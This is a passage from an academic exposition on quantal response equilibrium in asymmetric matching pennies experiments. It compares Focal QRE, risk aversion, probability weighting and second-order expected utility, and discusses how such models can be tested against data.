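If researchers fit a separate λ to each game, QRE has one free parameter to match two choice frequencies. Fitting one λ to a whole experiment is a stricter test, and Goeree and colleagues (2018) say that using the same version of the model for all treatments is the norm.

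Estimates of λ differ widely between experiments even when the payoffs are in the same units. Turocy reports that McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates, with all payoffs in 1982 cents, were about 1.3 for O'Neill's card game and about 0.25 for the Rapoport and Boebel game. For Ochs's game, the estimates before the last block ranged from 1.57 to 3.31. These experiments used different people and procedures, so it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a common value. It is more reasonable to expect a shared λ for games that are nearly identical and draw on the same subjects.

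Goeree and Holt's one-shot games with Top/Left prizes of $3.20 and 44 cents are such a case. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, worked out what λ each group's choices imply, measuring payoffs in units of ten cents:

| Top/Left prize | λ implied by row players | λ implied by column players |
|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | 2.84 | 0.45 |
| 44 cents | 5.09 | 0.41 |

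The column players are very consistent. The row players seem six to twelve times as sensitive to payoffs as the column players, although both had the same instructions and came from the same university. In the $3.20 game, Top was worth only 11 cents more than Bottom on average, so a logit player needs a high λ to choose it 96 per cent of the time.

When Kovach and Tserenjigmid estimated one λ for both games, they got 0.629. With that value, the model predicts that row players choose Top 79 per cent of the time for the large prize and 35 per cent for the small one, but they actually chose it 96 and 8 per cent of the time. The predictions for how often column players choose Left were closer, at 19 per cent for the large prize, where the observed figure was 16, and 68 per cent for the small one, where it was 80.

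Their proposed solution is that some actions are focal, which means that people choose them more often than the expected payoffs warrant. An action may attract attention because it offers an unusually large prize, or because choosing it avoids regret. In the logit version, Focal QRE adds a bonus δ to the expected payoff of each focal action, and then applies the ordinary rule:

Probability of an action ∝ exp(λ × [expected payoff + δ if the action is focal])

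The equilibrium condition stays the same, so players account for how the bonus affects their opponents' choices. If δ is zero, or if all of a player's actions are focal, the model is ordinary QRE.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose a rule that identifies focal actions from the payoffs alone, so that researchers can't call an action focal just because people chose it. An action's greatest regret is the largest amount by which the other action could have paid more. An action is focal if its greatest regret is no more than the average for that player's actions. In the $3.20 game, the greatest regret is 40 cents for Top and $2.80 for Bottom, so Top is focal. In the 44-cent game, it is 40 cents for Top and 4 cents for Bottom, so Bottom is focal. The column player's two actions have equal greatest regret in both games, so neither gets an advantage.

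With one λ of 0.423 and one δ worth about 55 cents, Focal QRE predicts that row players choose Top 95 and 7.5 per cent of the time in the two games, and that column players choose Left 18 and 81 per cent of the time. All four figures are close to the observed ones. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, is 89.3 for ordinary QRE and 73.4 for Focal QRE. Giving each game its own δ raises it to 75.4, because the extra parameter barely improves the fit.

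The 55-cent bonus is large, however: five times the advantage that Top actually had over Bottom in the $3.20 game. Under the model, in effect, the row players were responding mainly to something other than expected payoffs, which resembles Goeree and Holt's view that lopsided payoffs swayed them. The evidence also comes from 100 choices, and the model uses two parameters to match four frequencies.

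Kovach and Tserenjigmid also apply the idea to a second experiment, in which Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey (2024) had people play three attacker-defender games, which are constant-sum games resembling asymmetric matching pennies. Play was close to Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in the other two. In one of those two, row players chose Up 59 per cent of the time although they lost slightly more with it than with Down on average (5.35 against 5.32). No logit QRE allows this if players are risk-neutral, but a slightly different frequency of Left would have removed the contradiction. Focal QRE fits all the games closely with a λ of 0.41, although the size of the bonus can vary from game to game.

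The repeated games pose a problem for this approach. Under the regret rule, Up is focal whenever X is above 1, so the bonus can only strengthen row players' preference for it. That improves the fit in Goeree and Holt's one-shot games, where row players reacted more strongly to the large prize than ordinary QRE predicts. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's X = 9 game, row players reacted less strongly than it predicts, and an exact fit would require a δ of about −1.3 points, a bias against Up that the model rules out. Focal QRE could still describe people's first reaction to a large prize if the attraction fades as they play, but then δ would have to depend on experience as well as payoffs.

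## Does risk aversion explain what noise does not?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts that row players favour Up when X is large, but it overstates how strongly. Goeree and colleagues (2002, published in a journal in 2003) suspected that subjects undervalue the large prize because they are risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Adding risk aversion brings QRE's predictions much closer to the data, and the estimated degree of risk aversion is almost the same in three separate experiments.

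### What risk aversion does to a large prize

Economists represent risk aversion with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the payoff grows. Goeree and colleagues use U(x) = x^(1−r), where r = 0 means the player is risk neutral and a higher r means more risk aversion. With r = 0.5, utility is the square root of the payoff, so a prize of 9 has only three times the utility of a prize of 1.

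With utility x^(1−r), payoffs of 0 and 1 are unchanged, so a risk-averse row player in asymmetric matching pennies behaves like a risk-neutral one whose prize for Up/Left is X^(1−r) instead of X.

If players have constant relative risk aversion r, Nash equilibrium predicts that the column player chooses Left with probability q = 1/(X^(1−r) + 1), where X is the row player's larger payoff. It still predicts that the row player chooses Up with probability p = 1/2, whatever the value of X. With r = 0.5, the predicted q is 25 per cent at X = 9 and 33 per cent at X = 4. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment, column players chose Left 24 and 33 per cent of the time, and row players chose Up 64 and 55 per cent of the time. Risk aversion alone therefore predicts the column players' choices almost exactly, but it cannot produce the own-payoff effect, in which row players choose Up more often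 when X is larger.

Noise can produce the effect, and risk aversion reduces its size. At X = 9 and λ = 3.5, risk-neutral QRE predicts p = 0.77 and q = 0.13. With a risk-aversion coefficient of r = 0.43, the prize of 9 has a utility of about 3.5, and the predictions become p = 0.65 and q = 0.26, close to the observed frequencies.

### A game with a safe and a risky action

In Ochs's games, noise and risk aversion both raise q above its Nash value, so it is hard to tell them apart. Goeree and colleagues designed another game, which they call Game 4, in which noise has almost no effect. The payoffs are in cents:

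| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

The row player's safe action is Up, which pays 200 or 160, and the risky action is Down, which pays 370 or 10. For the column player, Left is safe and Right is risky. If the row player chooses Up with probability p and the column player chooses Left with probability q, Up pays 150 − 320q more than Down on average, and Left pays 320p − 170 more than Right. Both differences are zero in the Nash equilibrium, so p = 0.53 and q = 0.47, and column players choose Right 53 per cent of the time.

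Risk-neutral QRE cannot put q above one half. If q were above one half, 150 − 320q would be negative, so Down would pay more than Up and row players would choose Up less than half the time. With p below one half, 320p − 170 would also be negative, so Right would pay more than Left and column players would choose Left less than half the time, which contradicts q being above one half. This argument relies only on people choosing the better action more often than the worse one, so it holds for every λ, for different λs in the two roles and for other choice rules with this property.

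Goeree and colleagues ran six sessions with 68 subjects, three at the University of Virginia and three at Caltech, where two of the groups came from Pasadena City College. Each subject played ten rounds in a fixed role against randomly drawn opponents. Column players chose Left 65 per cent of the time (q = 0.65). Left was the more common choice in every session, with a frequency of 52 to 72 per cent. If each session had been equally likely to favour Left or Right, the chance of all six favouring Left would have been 1 in 64.

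Goeree and colleagues prove that more risk aversion raises q in the logit equilibrium of this game. To compare utility functions, they set the utility of 10 cents at 0 and that of 370 cents at 1. A more concave function with the same endpoints is higher everywhere between them, so the safe payoffs become more attractive. Square-root utility, for example, raises the utility of 160 cents from 0.42 to 0.59 and that of 200 cents from 0.53 to 0.68.

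Both players then lean towards their safe actions. This raises q, because Left is the column players' safe action and because Right pays only 10 cents against Up, which row players now choose more often. But p could rise or fall. Safe payoffs draw row players towards Up, but Down pays 370 more often when column players choose Left more often.

Risk aversion alone does not fit the data from this game either. If everyone has the same utility function, the two indifference conditions imply that p + q = 1 in the Nash equilibrium, however risk averse people are. Square-root utility gives q = 0.65, exactly as observed. But it also gives p = 0.35, and the row players chose Up 47 per cent of the time. A model with both noise and risk aversion fits both frequencies.

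### Estimates from games and from lotteries

Goeree and colleagues estimated r and the error parameter together for each experiment. They found r = 0.42 for Ochs's three games, 0.44 for Game 4 and 0.43 for McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games. The standard errors were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.02, so each estimate is clearly above zero. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, refitted the model to the last two experiments and got 0.45 and 0.43.

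An estimate of r from a game depends on the theory of how people play, so Goeree and colleagues also measured risk aversion without an opponent. The people who played Game 4, and a dozen others, each made ten choices between two lotteries with the same payoffs as the game. The safe lottery paid 200 cents with some probability and 160 otherwise, and the risky one paid 370 cents with the same probability and 10 otherwise. Over the ten choices, that probability rose from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

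A risk-neutral person would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. Subjects chose it 5.4 times on average, and most commonly six times. The estimate of r from all 800 choices was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. When Goeree and colleagues put the r and the error parameter estimated from the lottery choices into their model of Game 4, the predicted equilibrium was close to the observed frequencies. This is their best evidence, because the prediction used no data from play in the game.

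The amount of noise is much less stable. The estimated error parameter μ was 0.010 for Ochs's games, 0.150 for Game 4 and 0.042 for McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games, so λ varied fifteenfold. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures. But Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, found that even with risk aversion included, λ still varied more than threefold across McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games, compared with about tenfold without it.

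### The missing scale effect

Beggs fitted QRE with and without risk aversion, using the same parameters for all the games in each experiment. Each cell below gives p, then q.

| Game | Observed | Risk-neutral QRE | Risk-averse QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 9 | 0.595, 0.258 | 0.651, 0.265 | 0.585, 0.261 |
| Ochs, X = 4 | 0.542, 0.336 | 0.617, 0.312 | 0.556, 0.334 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, X = 9 | 0.643, 0.241 | 0.723, 0.122 | 0.648, 0.262 |
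| The same, column's payoffs × 4 | 0.630, 0.244 | 0.560, 0.105 | 0.574, 0.242 |
| The same, all payoffs × 4 | 0.594, 0.257 | 0.562, 0.101 | 0.578, 0.232 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, X = 4 | 0.550, 0.328 | 0.639, 0.226 | 0.591, 0.346 |
| Game 4 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.65 |

Adding risk aversion to QRE most improves its predictions of the frequency of Left. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games, risk-neutral QRE predicts about half the observed frequency or less whenever X = 9, and risk-averse QRE is within 0.025 of it. Risk aversion raises the log-likelihood for their experiment from −6,288 to −5,927, and the maximum for any model of the group frequencies is −5,911. Noisy Nash reaches only −6,053, even with a separate γ for each game.

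Risk aversion also reduces the predicted effect of larger payoffs, an effect McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber did not find. Multiplying a payoff by four multiplies its utility by 4^0.57, or about 2.2, so choices should sharpen only about half as much as risk-neutral QRE implies. When only the column players' payoffs are larger, risk-neutral QRE predicts that the frequency of Up falls from 0.72 to 0.56, and risk-averse QRE predicts a fall from 0.65 to 0.57. The observed fall was from 0.64 to 0.63, so risk aversion removes about half of the error in the predicted fall.

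Goeree and colleagues instead emphasise what happens when the row players' payoffs are also multiplied by four. Their model predicts almost no further change in Up, and they regard the observed change as small too. This doesn't favour risk aversion, because risk-neutral QRE also predicts almost no change, from 0.560 to 0.562.

Neither version can explain the last rounds of Ochs's X = 4 game. Beggs's average for p is 0.542 over all 64 rounds, while the average over the first 52 is 0.561, so p averaged about 0.46 in the last twelve. The drop below one half in rounds 49 to 52 therefore persisted. No QRE of this game has p below one half when r is below 1.

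### Do lottery tickets make people risk neutral?

Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, which was meant to make them behave as if they were risk neutral, with r equal to zero. The estimate of r from his data was 0.42, about the same as in the experiments that paid cash, and Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed.

Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) explain in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* that the method depends on people maximising expected utility. Subjects must also combine probabilities correctly. They must value a half chance of winning 80 tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of the prize, the same as a 40 per cent chance of the prize.

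Experiments that test the method directly disagree:

- Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in tickets and another in money for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when subjects could easily look up each lottery's expected value.
- Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) found that tickets moved choices significantly towards risk neutrality.
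- Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitudes, with each ticket worth a 1 per cent chance of 5 euros. Only 34 per cent made the risk-neutral choice in one test and 17 per cent in the other. In the second test, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of 947 people who had taken it for money in the same laboratory.

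None of these experiments found that tickets make most people risk neutral, so using them probably did not remove the effect of risk aversion from Ochs's results. The estimate of 0.42 is weaker evidence of this than the direct tests, because r reflects anything that makes a prize of 9 points count for less than nine times a prize of 1 point. Subjects may respond less than proportionally to larger numbers, whatever the numbers stand for. That would explain why r is the same for tickets and cash, and why people seem so cautious about prizes of at most a few dollars, which can hardly affect their standard of living.

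### Misjudged probabilities

People may also undervalue a gamble because they misjudge its probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. Goeree and colleagues replaced risk aversion in their model with a weighting function of this kind. When the function's parameter δ is 1, people weight probabilities correctly, and when it is below 1, they make the errors that Kahneman and Tversky described.

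The model fitted Ochs's data nearly as well as risk aversion did (log-likelihood −2,075 against −2,072), but the estimated δ was 1.32 (standard error 0.09). This implies that people give too little weight to low probabilities, the opposite of the usual finding.

Row players win the large prize only if the column player chooses Left, which happens about a quarter of the time at X = 9. Overweighting that low probability would make Up even more attractive, and the model already overpredicts Up. To fit the data, the model must give less weight to the probability or less utility to the prize, and there is much more independent evidence for reducing the prize's utility.

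### Mixing as a hedge

Beggs's model includes risk aversion but not noise. Its players have second-order expected utility, which means that they are risk averse about what the opponent will do but not about their own randomising, perhaps because they are more confident about probabilities they set themselves. The model could also explain why paying people in lottery tickets does not make them risk neutral in games, because a player who treats the two sources of risk differently does not combine their probabilities.

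For each action the opponent could take, the player averages the payoffs from their own mixture, applies a concave utility function U to that average, and then averages over the opponent's actions. In asymmetric matching pennies, the row player chooses p to maximise

qU(pX) + (1 − q)U(1 − p).

A row player who always chooses Up gets nothing if the column player chooses Right, and choosing Down some of the time insures against this. Players therefore want to mix even when one action pays more on average, as many of Ochs's subjects did when they divided their ten plays. If U(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), where ε measures risk aversion, the equilibrium is

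p/(1 − p) = X^[ε(1−ε)/(1+ε²)] and q/(1 − q) = X^[−(1−ε)/(1+ε²)].

At ε = 0 this is the Nash equilibrium. For any ε between 0 and 1, p rises with X, so the model produces an own-payoff effect even if players make no errors.

The estimates of ε are 0.43 for Ochs's games, 0.41 for McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's and 0.48 for Game 4. Multiplying payoffs by a constant has no effect in this model, so the model predicts p = 0.612 and q = 0.246 in all three of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games with X = 9. The observed p ranged from 0.594 to 0.643 and the observed q from 0.241 to 0.257. The model's log-likelihood for their experiment is −5,918, higher than that of risk-averse QRE, which has one more parameter. The data are also consistent with a single ε for all four games, whereas statistical tests reject a single set of parameters for either version of QRE.

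However, the model can produce only a small own-payoff effect. The exponent in the formula for p peaks at 0.207, when ε is about 0.41, so p cannot exceed 0.61 at X = 9. The estimates for both sets of repeated games are almost exactly at this maximum, and the observed p of 0.643 is above it. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot game with X = 7, the limit is 0.60 if people value payoffs relative to the lowest one, but 96 per cent of row players chose Top. Beggs applies the model only to games that people played many times, where equilibrium is a more reasonable assumption.

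The model also does badly in constant-sum games. In the equilibrium of such a game, a player's mixture earns the same average payoff whatever the opponent does, so there is no risk to hedge against and the model predicts Nash equilibrium for every ε. In the first of the six constant-sum games among Selten and Chmura's twelve, column players chose Left 69 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent in the Nash equilibrium and 63 per cent in the QRE that Beggs fitted. Over all twelve games, QRE fits far better than second-order expected utility.

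### The cost of a second parameter

If both r and λ are free, every point inside the bend of the risk-neutral QRE curve becomes a possible equilibrium. A good fit to a single game is then weak evidence for the model, because two parameters can match two frequencies exactly.

In Game 4, for example, risk-averse QRE fits almost perfectly, with a log-likelihood of −455.2, against −457.0 for second-order expected utility, which has one parameter. Risk-averse QRE also has the lower (better) value on the Akaike criterion, which suits prediction, at 914.4 against 916.1. But second-order expected utility does better on the Bayesian information criterion, at 919.9 against 922.1, and Beggs considers that criterion's heavier penalty better suited to explanation.

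A better test is whether the same r works in several games. It nearly does within McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment, where solving the two equilibrium equations separately for each game gives values of r between about 0.33 and 0.48. But Beggs estimates r at only 0.16 in Selten and Chmura's games, so the agreement around 0.43 does not extend to every game of this type. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) found that allowing for risk aversion hardly changed the number of subjects whose choices were inconsistent with QRE. They attribute this to the small differences in payoffs between their games.

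*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) adds even more flexibility by combining errors with aversion to the opponent's randomness. Its aim is to find equilibria that learning algorithms can compute efficiently. The model reproduces average play in Game 4 and in Selten and Chmura's twelve games to within 1 per cent. But the paper chooses at least two parameters separately for each game to match only two frequencies, so the close match is not a test of the model.

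## Could any data contradict quantal response equilibrium?

Even without the free parameters that risk aversion and focal bonuses add, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in its most general form can fit any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Haile and colleagues proved that, for any game with finitely many players and actions, some set of random payoff terms makes such frequencies a QRE. The logit rule is more restrictive because it assumes that the random terms are independent and come from the same distribution. If a researcher drops either assumption, even while keeping the other, the model can fit every possible result of a single game, however many times people play it.

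### How to rig the random terms

Goeree and colleagues (2005) illustrate the theorem with one person who chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. To make the model predict that this person picks the worse option 90 per cent of the time, we can set the random term on the better option to 0 and the term on the worse option to +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The second term averages zero, as the model requires. Nine times in ten, the worse option appears to be worth 3, so the person picks it over the option worth 2.

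Those terms are independent but have different distributions. Terms with the same distribution also work if they depend on each other. Suppose the better option's term is drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, and the worse option's term is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both terms are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and subtracting 10 from each makes their averages zero. Yet the worse option gets the larger term, and wins, whenever the draw is below 18.

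The same trick works in a game, because each player's expected payoffs follow from the other's observed frequencies. In rounds 49 to 52 of Ochs's X = 4 game, row players chose Up 45.5 per cent of the time, although its expected payoff was 1.14 and Down's was 0.72. The model fits their choices if Up has no random term and Down has one that equals +1 with probability 0.545 and −1.20 otherwise. A similar term on Right fits the column players' choices. With both terms, the observed frequencies are an exact QRE, which they cannot be in any logit model.

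Nobody would believe in these particular terms, but milder departures from the standard assumption are plausible. Haile and colleagues point out that larger payoffs might come with larger random terms, and that similar actions might have similar ones. With three or more actions, even an innocent-looking difference can upset the model. Goeree and colleagues consider options worth 1, 2 and 3 with independent, normally distributed terms, where the first has a variance of 10 and the others 0.01. The person then picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. (Goeree and colleagues put the first figure at about half, which would take a much larger variance.)

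### Regular QRE

Their remedy is to restrict the choice probabilities directly. A regular QRE is one in which each player's response to expected payoffs satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has a probability above zero.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
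- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

The rigged examples violate monotonicity. Independent and identically distributed random terms always satisfy it. With two actions, it is enough that each term is equally likely to be the larger, as with two independent normal terms that have the same mean but different variances. Regular QRE also covers response rules that no additive random terms can produce, such as Luce's ratio rule.

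In asymmetric matching pennies with X above 1, every regular QRE has p between 1/2 and 1 and q between 1/(X + 1) and 1/2. These testable limits follow from monotonicity alone, because the argument that confined the crossing point of the logit curves to this rectangle needs only that people choose the better action more often. The rectangle covers (X − 1)/[4(X + 1)] of all possible outcomes, which is 20 per cent at X = 9 and 15 per cent at X = 4. The share never exceeds a quarter, and at X = 1 the rectangle shrinks to the single point (0.5, 0.5). If X is below 1, the limits are reversed, with p at most 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 1/(X + 1).

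Most of the experiments pass:

| Game | Share of outcomes permitted | Observed p, q | Inside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 9 | 20% | 0.595, 0.258 | Yes |
| Ochs, X = 4, rounds 1–16 | 15% | 0.527, 0.366 | Yes |
| Ochs, X = 4, rounds 17–32 | 15% | 0.573, 0.393 | Yes |
| Ochs, X = 4, rounds 33–48 | 15% | 0.610, 0.302 | Yes |
| Ochs, X = 4, rounds 49–52 | 15% | 0.455, 0.285 | No |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, X = 9 | 20% | 0.643, 0.241 | Yes |
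| The same, column's payoffs × 4 | 20% | 0.630, 0.244 | Yes |
| The same, all payoffs × 4 | 20% | 0.594, 0.257 | Yes |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, X = 4 | 15% | 0.550, 0.328 | Yes |
| Goeree and Holt, one-shot, X = 7 | 19% | 0.96, 0.16 | Yes |
| Goeree and Holt, one-shot, X = 0.1 | 20% | 0.08, 0.80 | Yes |
| Game 4 (safe and risky actions) | 3% | 0.47, 0.65 | No |

The last block of Ochs's X = 4 game lies outside the limits, but not significantly. If each of the row players' 32 decisions counts as one coin toss, the block's p of 0.455 is half a standard error below 0.5. Adding the final twelve rounds, in which p averaged about 0.46, gives 128 decisions and a gap of about one standard error. If all 1,280 plays were independent, the gap would be three standard errors.

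The model clearly fails in Game 4, where monotonicity allows only two thin strips of outcomes and the model needs risk aversion to fit the data. In asymmetric matching pennies, risk aversion only narrows the limits, because it raises the lowest permitted q. With r = 0.43, the share of outcomes permitted falls to 14 per cent at X = 9 and 9 per cent at X = 4, and the results of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games still fall within the limits.

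A result inside the rectangle is not evidence for QRE in particular, because second-order expected utility, in which players hedge and make no errors, also always predicts a point there. Noisy Nash predicts points along the rectangle's edge, at p = 1/2. The test is also weaker in some games than in others. Goeree and colleagues (2018) note that QRE can explain any rate of cooperation below one half in a prisoner's dilemma. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers work out the full range of outcomes QRE permits before they interpret a fit.

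Pairing games makes the theory easier to contradict. The rectangles for a game with X above 1 and a game with X below 1 touch only at the centre, so no regular response rule can produce the same off-centre behaviour in both games. The outcomes of Goeree and Holt's two one-shot games each fell in the predicted rectangle, as only about 4 per cent of all possible pairs of outcomes would. This test doesn't require the random terms to have the same distribution in the two games.

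### Giving both players the same response rule

A logit model can match McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's X = 9 game exactly only if λ is about 0.4 for row players and 4.0 for column players. That tenfold gap is hard to justify when players are assigned to roles at random.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, respond to this objection with a restriction that doesn't depend on the logit formula. A symmetric QRE is a regular QRE in which both players have the same response rule, the rule depends only on payoff differences, and the labels of the actions don't matter. With two actions, the probability of choosing the better one rises with the size of the payoff difference, which they call the player's stakes. Because both players follow the same rule, the data can fit a symmetric QRE only if the player with higher stakes chooses the better action more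 often.

In asymmetric matching pennies, the row player's stakes are (X + 1)q − 1 and the column player's are 2p − 1. The row player takes the better action with probability p and the column player with probability 1 − q. The player with more at stake must take the better action more often, so p must exceed 1 − q exactly when (X + 1)q exceeds 2p. This cuts the permitted share of possible outcomes to 12 per cent at X = 9 and 8 per cent at X = 4. The permitted outcomes form two patches that meet at a single point, p = (X + 1)/(X + 3) and q = 2/(X + 3). The logit curve and close relatives such as the probit version have to pass through that point to get from random play to Nash equilibrium. At X = 4 the point is (5/7, 2/7), which can be checked by hand.

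Friedman and Mauersberger compared three versions of QRE on McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games and Selten and Chmura's twelve. For each game, they found the outcome closest to the data that each version allowed, and tested whether that outcome could have generated the data.

| | Logit | Symmetric | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of outcomes permitted | A curve, with no area | 8% | 18% |
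| Average distance from the data | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Games in which the test rejects the closest outcome (of 16) | 11 | 6 | 2 |

Nash equilibrium predictions are off by 0.147 on average. Symmetric QRE does well in Selten and Chmura's games, but all four of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's results fall outside the range it allows, three of them significantly. The X = 9 pattern, in which row players had more to gain but column players chose their better action more often, recurs in all four games.

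Friedman and Mauersberger suspect that the column player's problem is easier. Right is better whenever Up is more common than Down, whereas a row player has to weigh a prize of 9 against its probability. The one-shot games are evidence against this as a general explanation, because with a prize of $3.20, row players chose their better action more often than column players did, even though they had less to gain from it.

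Risk aversion is another possible explanation. If a prize of 9 has a utility of 3.5, as it does when r = 0.43, Up's advantage in the X = 9 game drops from 1.41 to 0.08, while Right's stays at 0.29. The column players then have more at stake than the row players, and the same is true in the other three games. All four results become symmetric QRE.

### Comparing behaviour across games

The theorem of Haile and colleagues allows a new set of random terms for every game. They propose to rule this out by assuming invariance, meaning that the distribution of the terms stays the same when payoffs change. The terms can still be skewed or correlated to any degree. A player with two actions chooses Up when its expected advantage over Down exceeds the difference between the random terms. Under invariance, a larger advantage can therefore never make Up less common.

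McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data allow a rough check. The table lists their games in order of Up's advantage, measured in points.

| Game | Up's advantage | Frequency of Up | Right's advantage | Frequency of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 4 | 0.64 | 0.550 | 0.10 | 0.672 |
| X = 9 | 1.41 | 0.643 | 0.29 | 0.759 |
| X = 9, column's payoffs × 4 | 1.44 | 0.630 | 1.04 | 0.756 |
| X = 9, all payoffs × 4 | 6.28 | 0.594 | 0.75 | 0.743 |

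When Up's advantage rises from 1.41 to 6.28, the frequency of Up falls from 0.643 to 0.594. The fall is 2.7 standard errors if every play is independent, and fewer once we allow for players' lasting habits. A nearly flat response curve could pass the test, but it would mean that row players choose Down almost four times in ten however much Up pays. Risk aversion with r = 0.43 doesn't change the order of the two games.

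The result is easier to accept if errors grow with the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues (2005) observe that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Under a power version of Luce's rule, only the ratio between payoffs matters, so multiplying them all by four has no direct effect. Up was worth 2.9 times as much as Down in the ordinary X = 9 game and 3.1 times as much in the enlarged one, so the rule predicts almost no change in play. This version of Luce's rule is still a regular response rule, but it does not satisfy invariance.

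Games with three or more actions need a more general condition, and Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum use one called cyclic monotonicity in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. For two games, this means multiplying the change in each action's expected payoff by the change in its frequency and adding the products. Under invariance the sum cannot be negative, because on balance people must move towards the actions whose payoffs improved. Similar sums around cycles of three or four games add restrictions that pairwise comparisons miss.

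The researchers recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, to play four versions of O'Neill's card game with a One, a Two and a Joker. Only the row player's payoffs differed between versions. Subjects met a new opponent each round, played both roles and made 40 choices each. The first and fourth versions differ only in the row player's payoff when both players show a One, which rises from 10 to 20. The expected payoffs below are calculated from the column players' observed frequencies.

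| Row player's card | Expected payoff, version 1 | Expected payoff, version 4 | Frequency, version 1 | Frequency, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| Two | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Row players chose the One much more often after its prize went up, even though column players also showed more Ones, which made the Two the best reply. The sum of products is −0.09, which invariance rules out.

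The researchers tested all 40 inequalities together using a statistic that sums the squared violations. It was 68.2, above the 5 per cent critical value of 30.0, so they rejected QRE for the pooled data. Every significant violation came from the row role, where payoffs changed between versions. The statistic was zero for the column role, where payoffs stayed the same.

The evidence against QRE was weaker for individual subjects. The test rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5 per cent level, when about five rejections would be expected by chance. This version of the test assumed that subjects expected opponents to play as they themselves did in the opposite role. When the test used opponents' actual frequencies instead, it rejected QRE for 7 subjects as row players and 16 as column players. The researchers conclude that QRE is more plausible once people are allowed to differ. But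 the test has little power with 40 choices, and the simulations that showed it to be reliable used at least 1,000.

Differences in sensitivity alone cannot explain the pooled result either. If the inequality holds for each person, it also holds for their average, provided that the same people play every version and expect the same payoffs. The average could violate it if people held different beliefs about their opponents, or if different people played in different sessions. But averaging does undermine the usual logit model. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, showed that a single representative player can stand in for a varied population, but that this player's random terms are almost never independent and identically distributed, even if every individual's are.

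*Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2023) extended tests of this kind to two-action games in which players' types vary continuously.

### What a good fit is worth

A good fit in one asymmetric matching pennies game shows that both groups chose their better action more than half the time. That is evidence against Nash equilibrium, in which neither action is better, but several rival models predict it too. The fit provides little evidence for the logit formula in particular, since probit and other symmetric rules produce similar curves.

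The claim that one response rule holds across games is much stronger, and so far the data support it less well. Goeree and colleagues (2018) call it normal practice to use a single rule across games, but Haile and colleagues found that most studies estimated a new λ for each treatment. Such studies can show that QRE describes each game, but not that it predicts how people will respond when the payoffs change.

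## Does play cycle around the equilibrium?

Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) both describe a steady state, in which the frequencies of Up and Left vary only by chance. But the incentives in matching pennies push play in a cycle: as Up becomes common, Right becomes the better reply, then Down, then Left, then Up again. With p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the cycle runs clockwise.

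Whether a group follows such a path, and whether the path ever closes in on the equilibrium, depends on how people adjust.

### Endless loops and closing spirals

The best-known theory of adjustment, replicator dynamics, comes from population biology. An action spreads when it pays more than the alternative, and it spreads faster when its advantage is larger. In asymmetric matching pennies, this means:

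rate of change of p = p(1 − p)[(X + 1)q − 1]

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)[1 − 2p]

The terms in square brackets are the advantages of Up over Down and of Left over Right. These equations keep the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q)^X constant, because the logarithm of p(1 − p) changes at the rate (1 − 2p)[(X + 1)q − 1] and the logarithm of q(1 − q)^X changes at the opposite rate. The product is largest at the Nash equilibrium, so a group that starts anywhere else never reaches it and circles forever on a closed loop. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits Akin and Losert with the equivalent result for constant-sum games.

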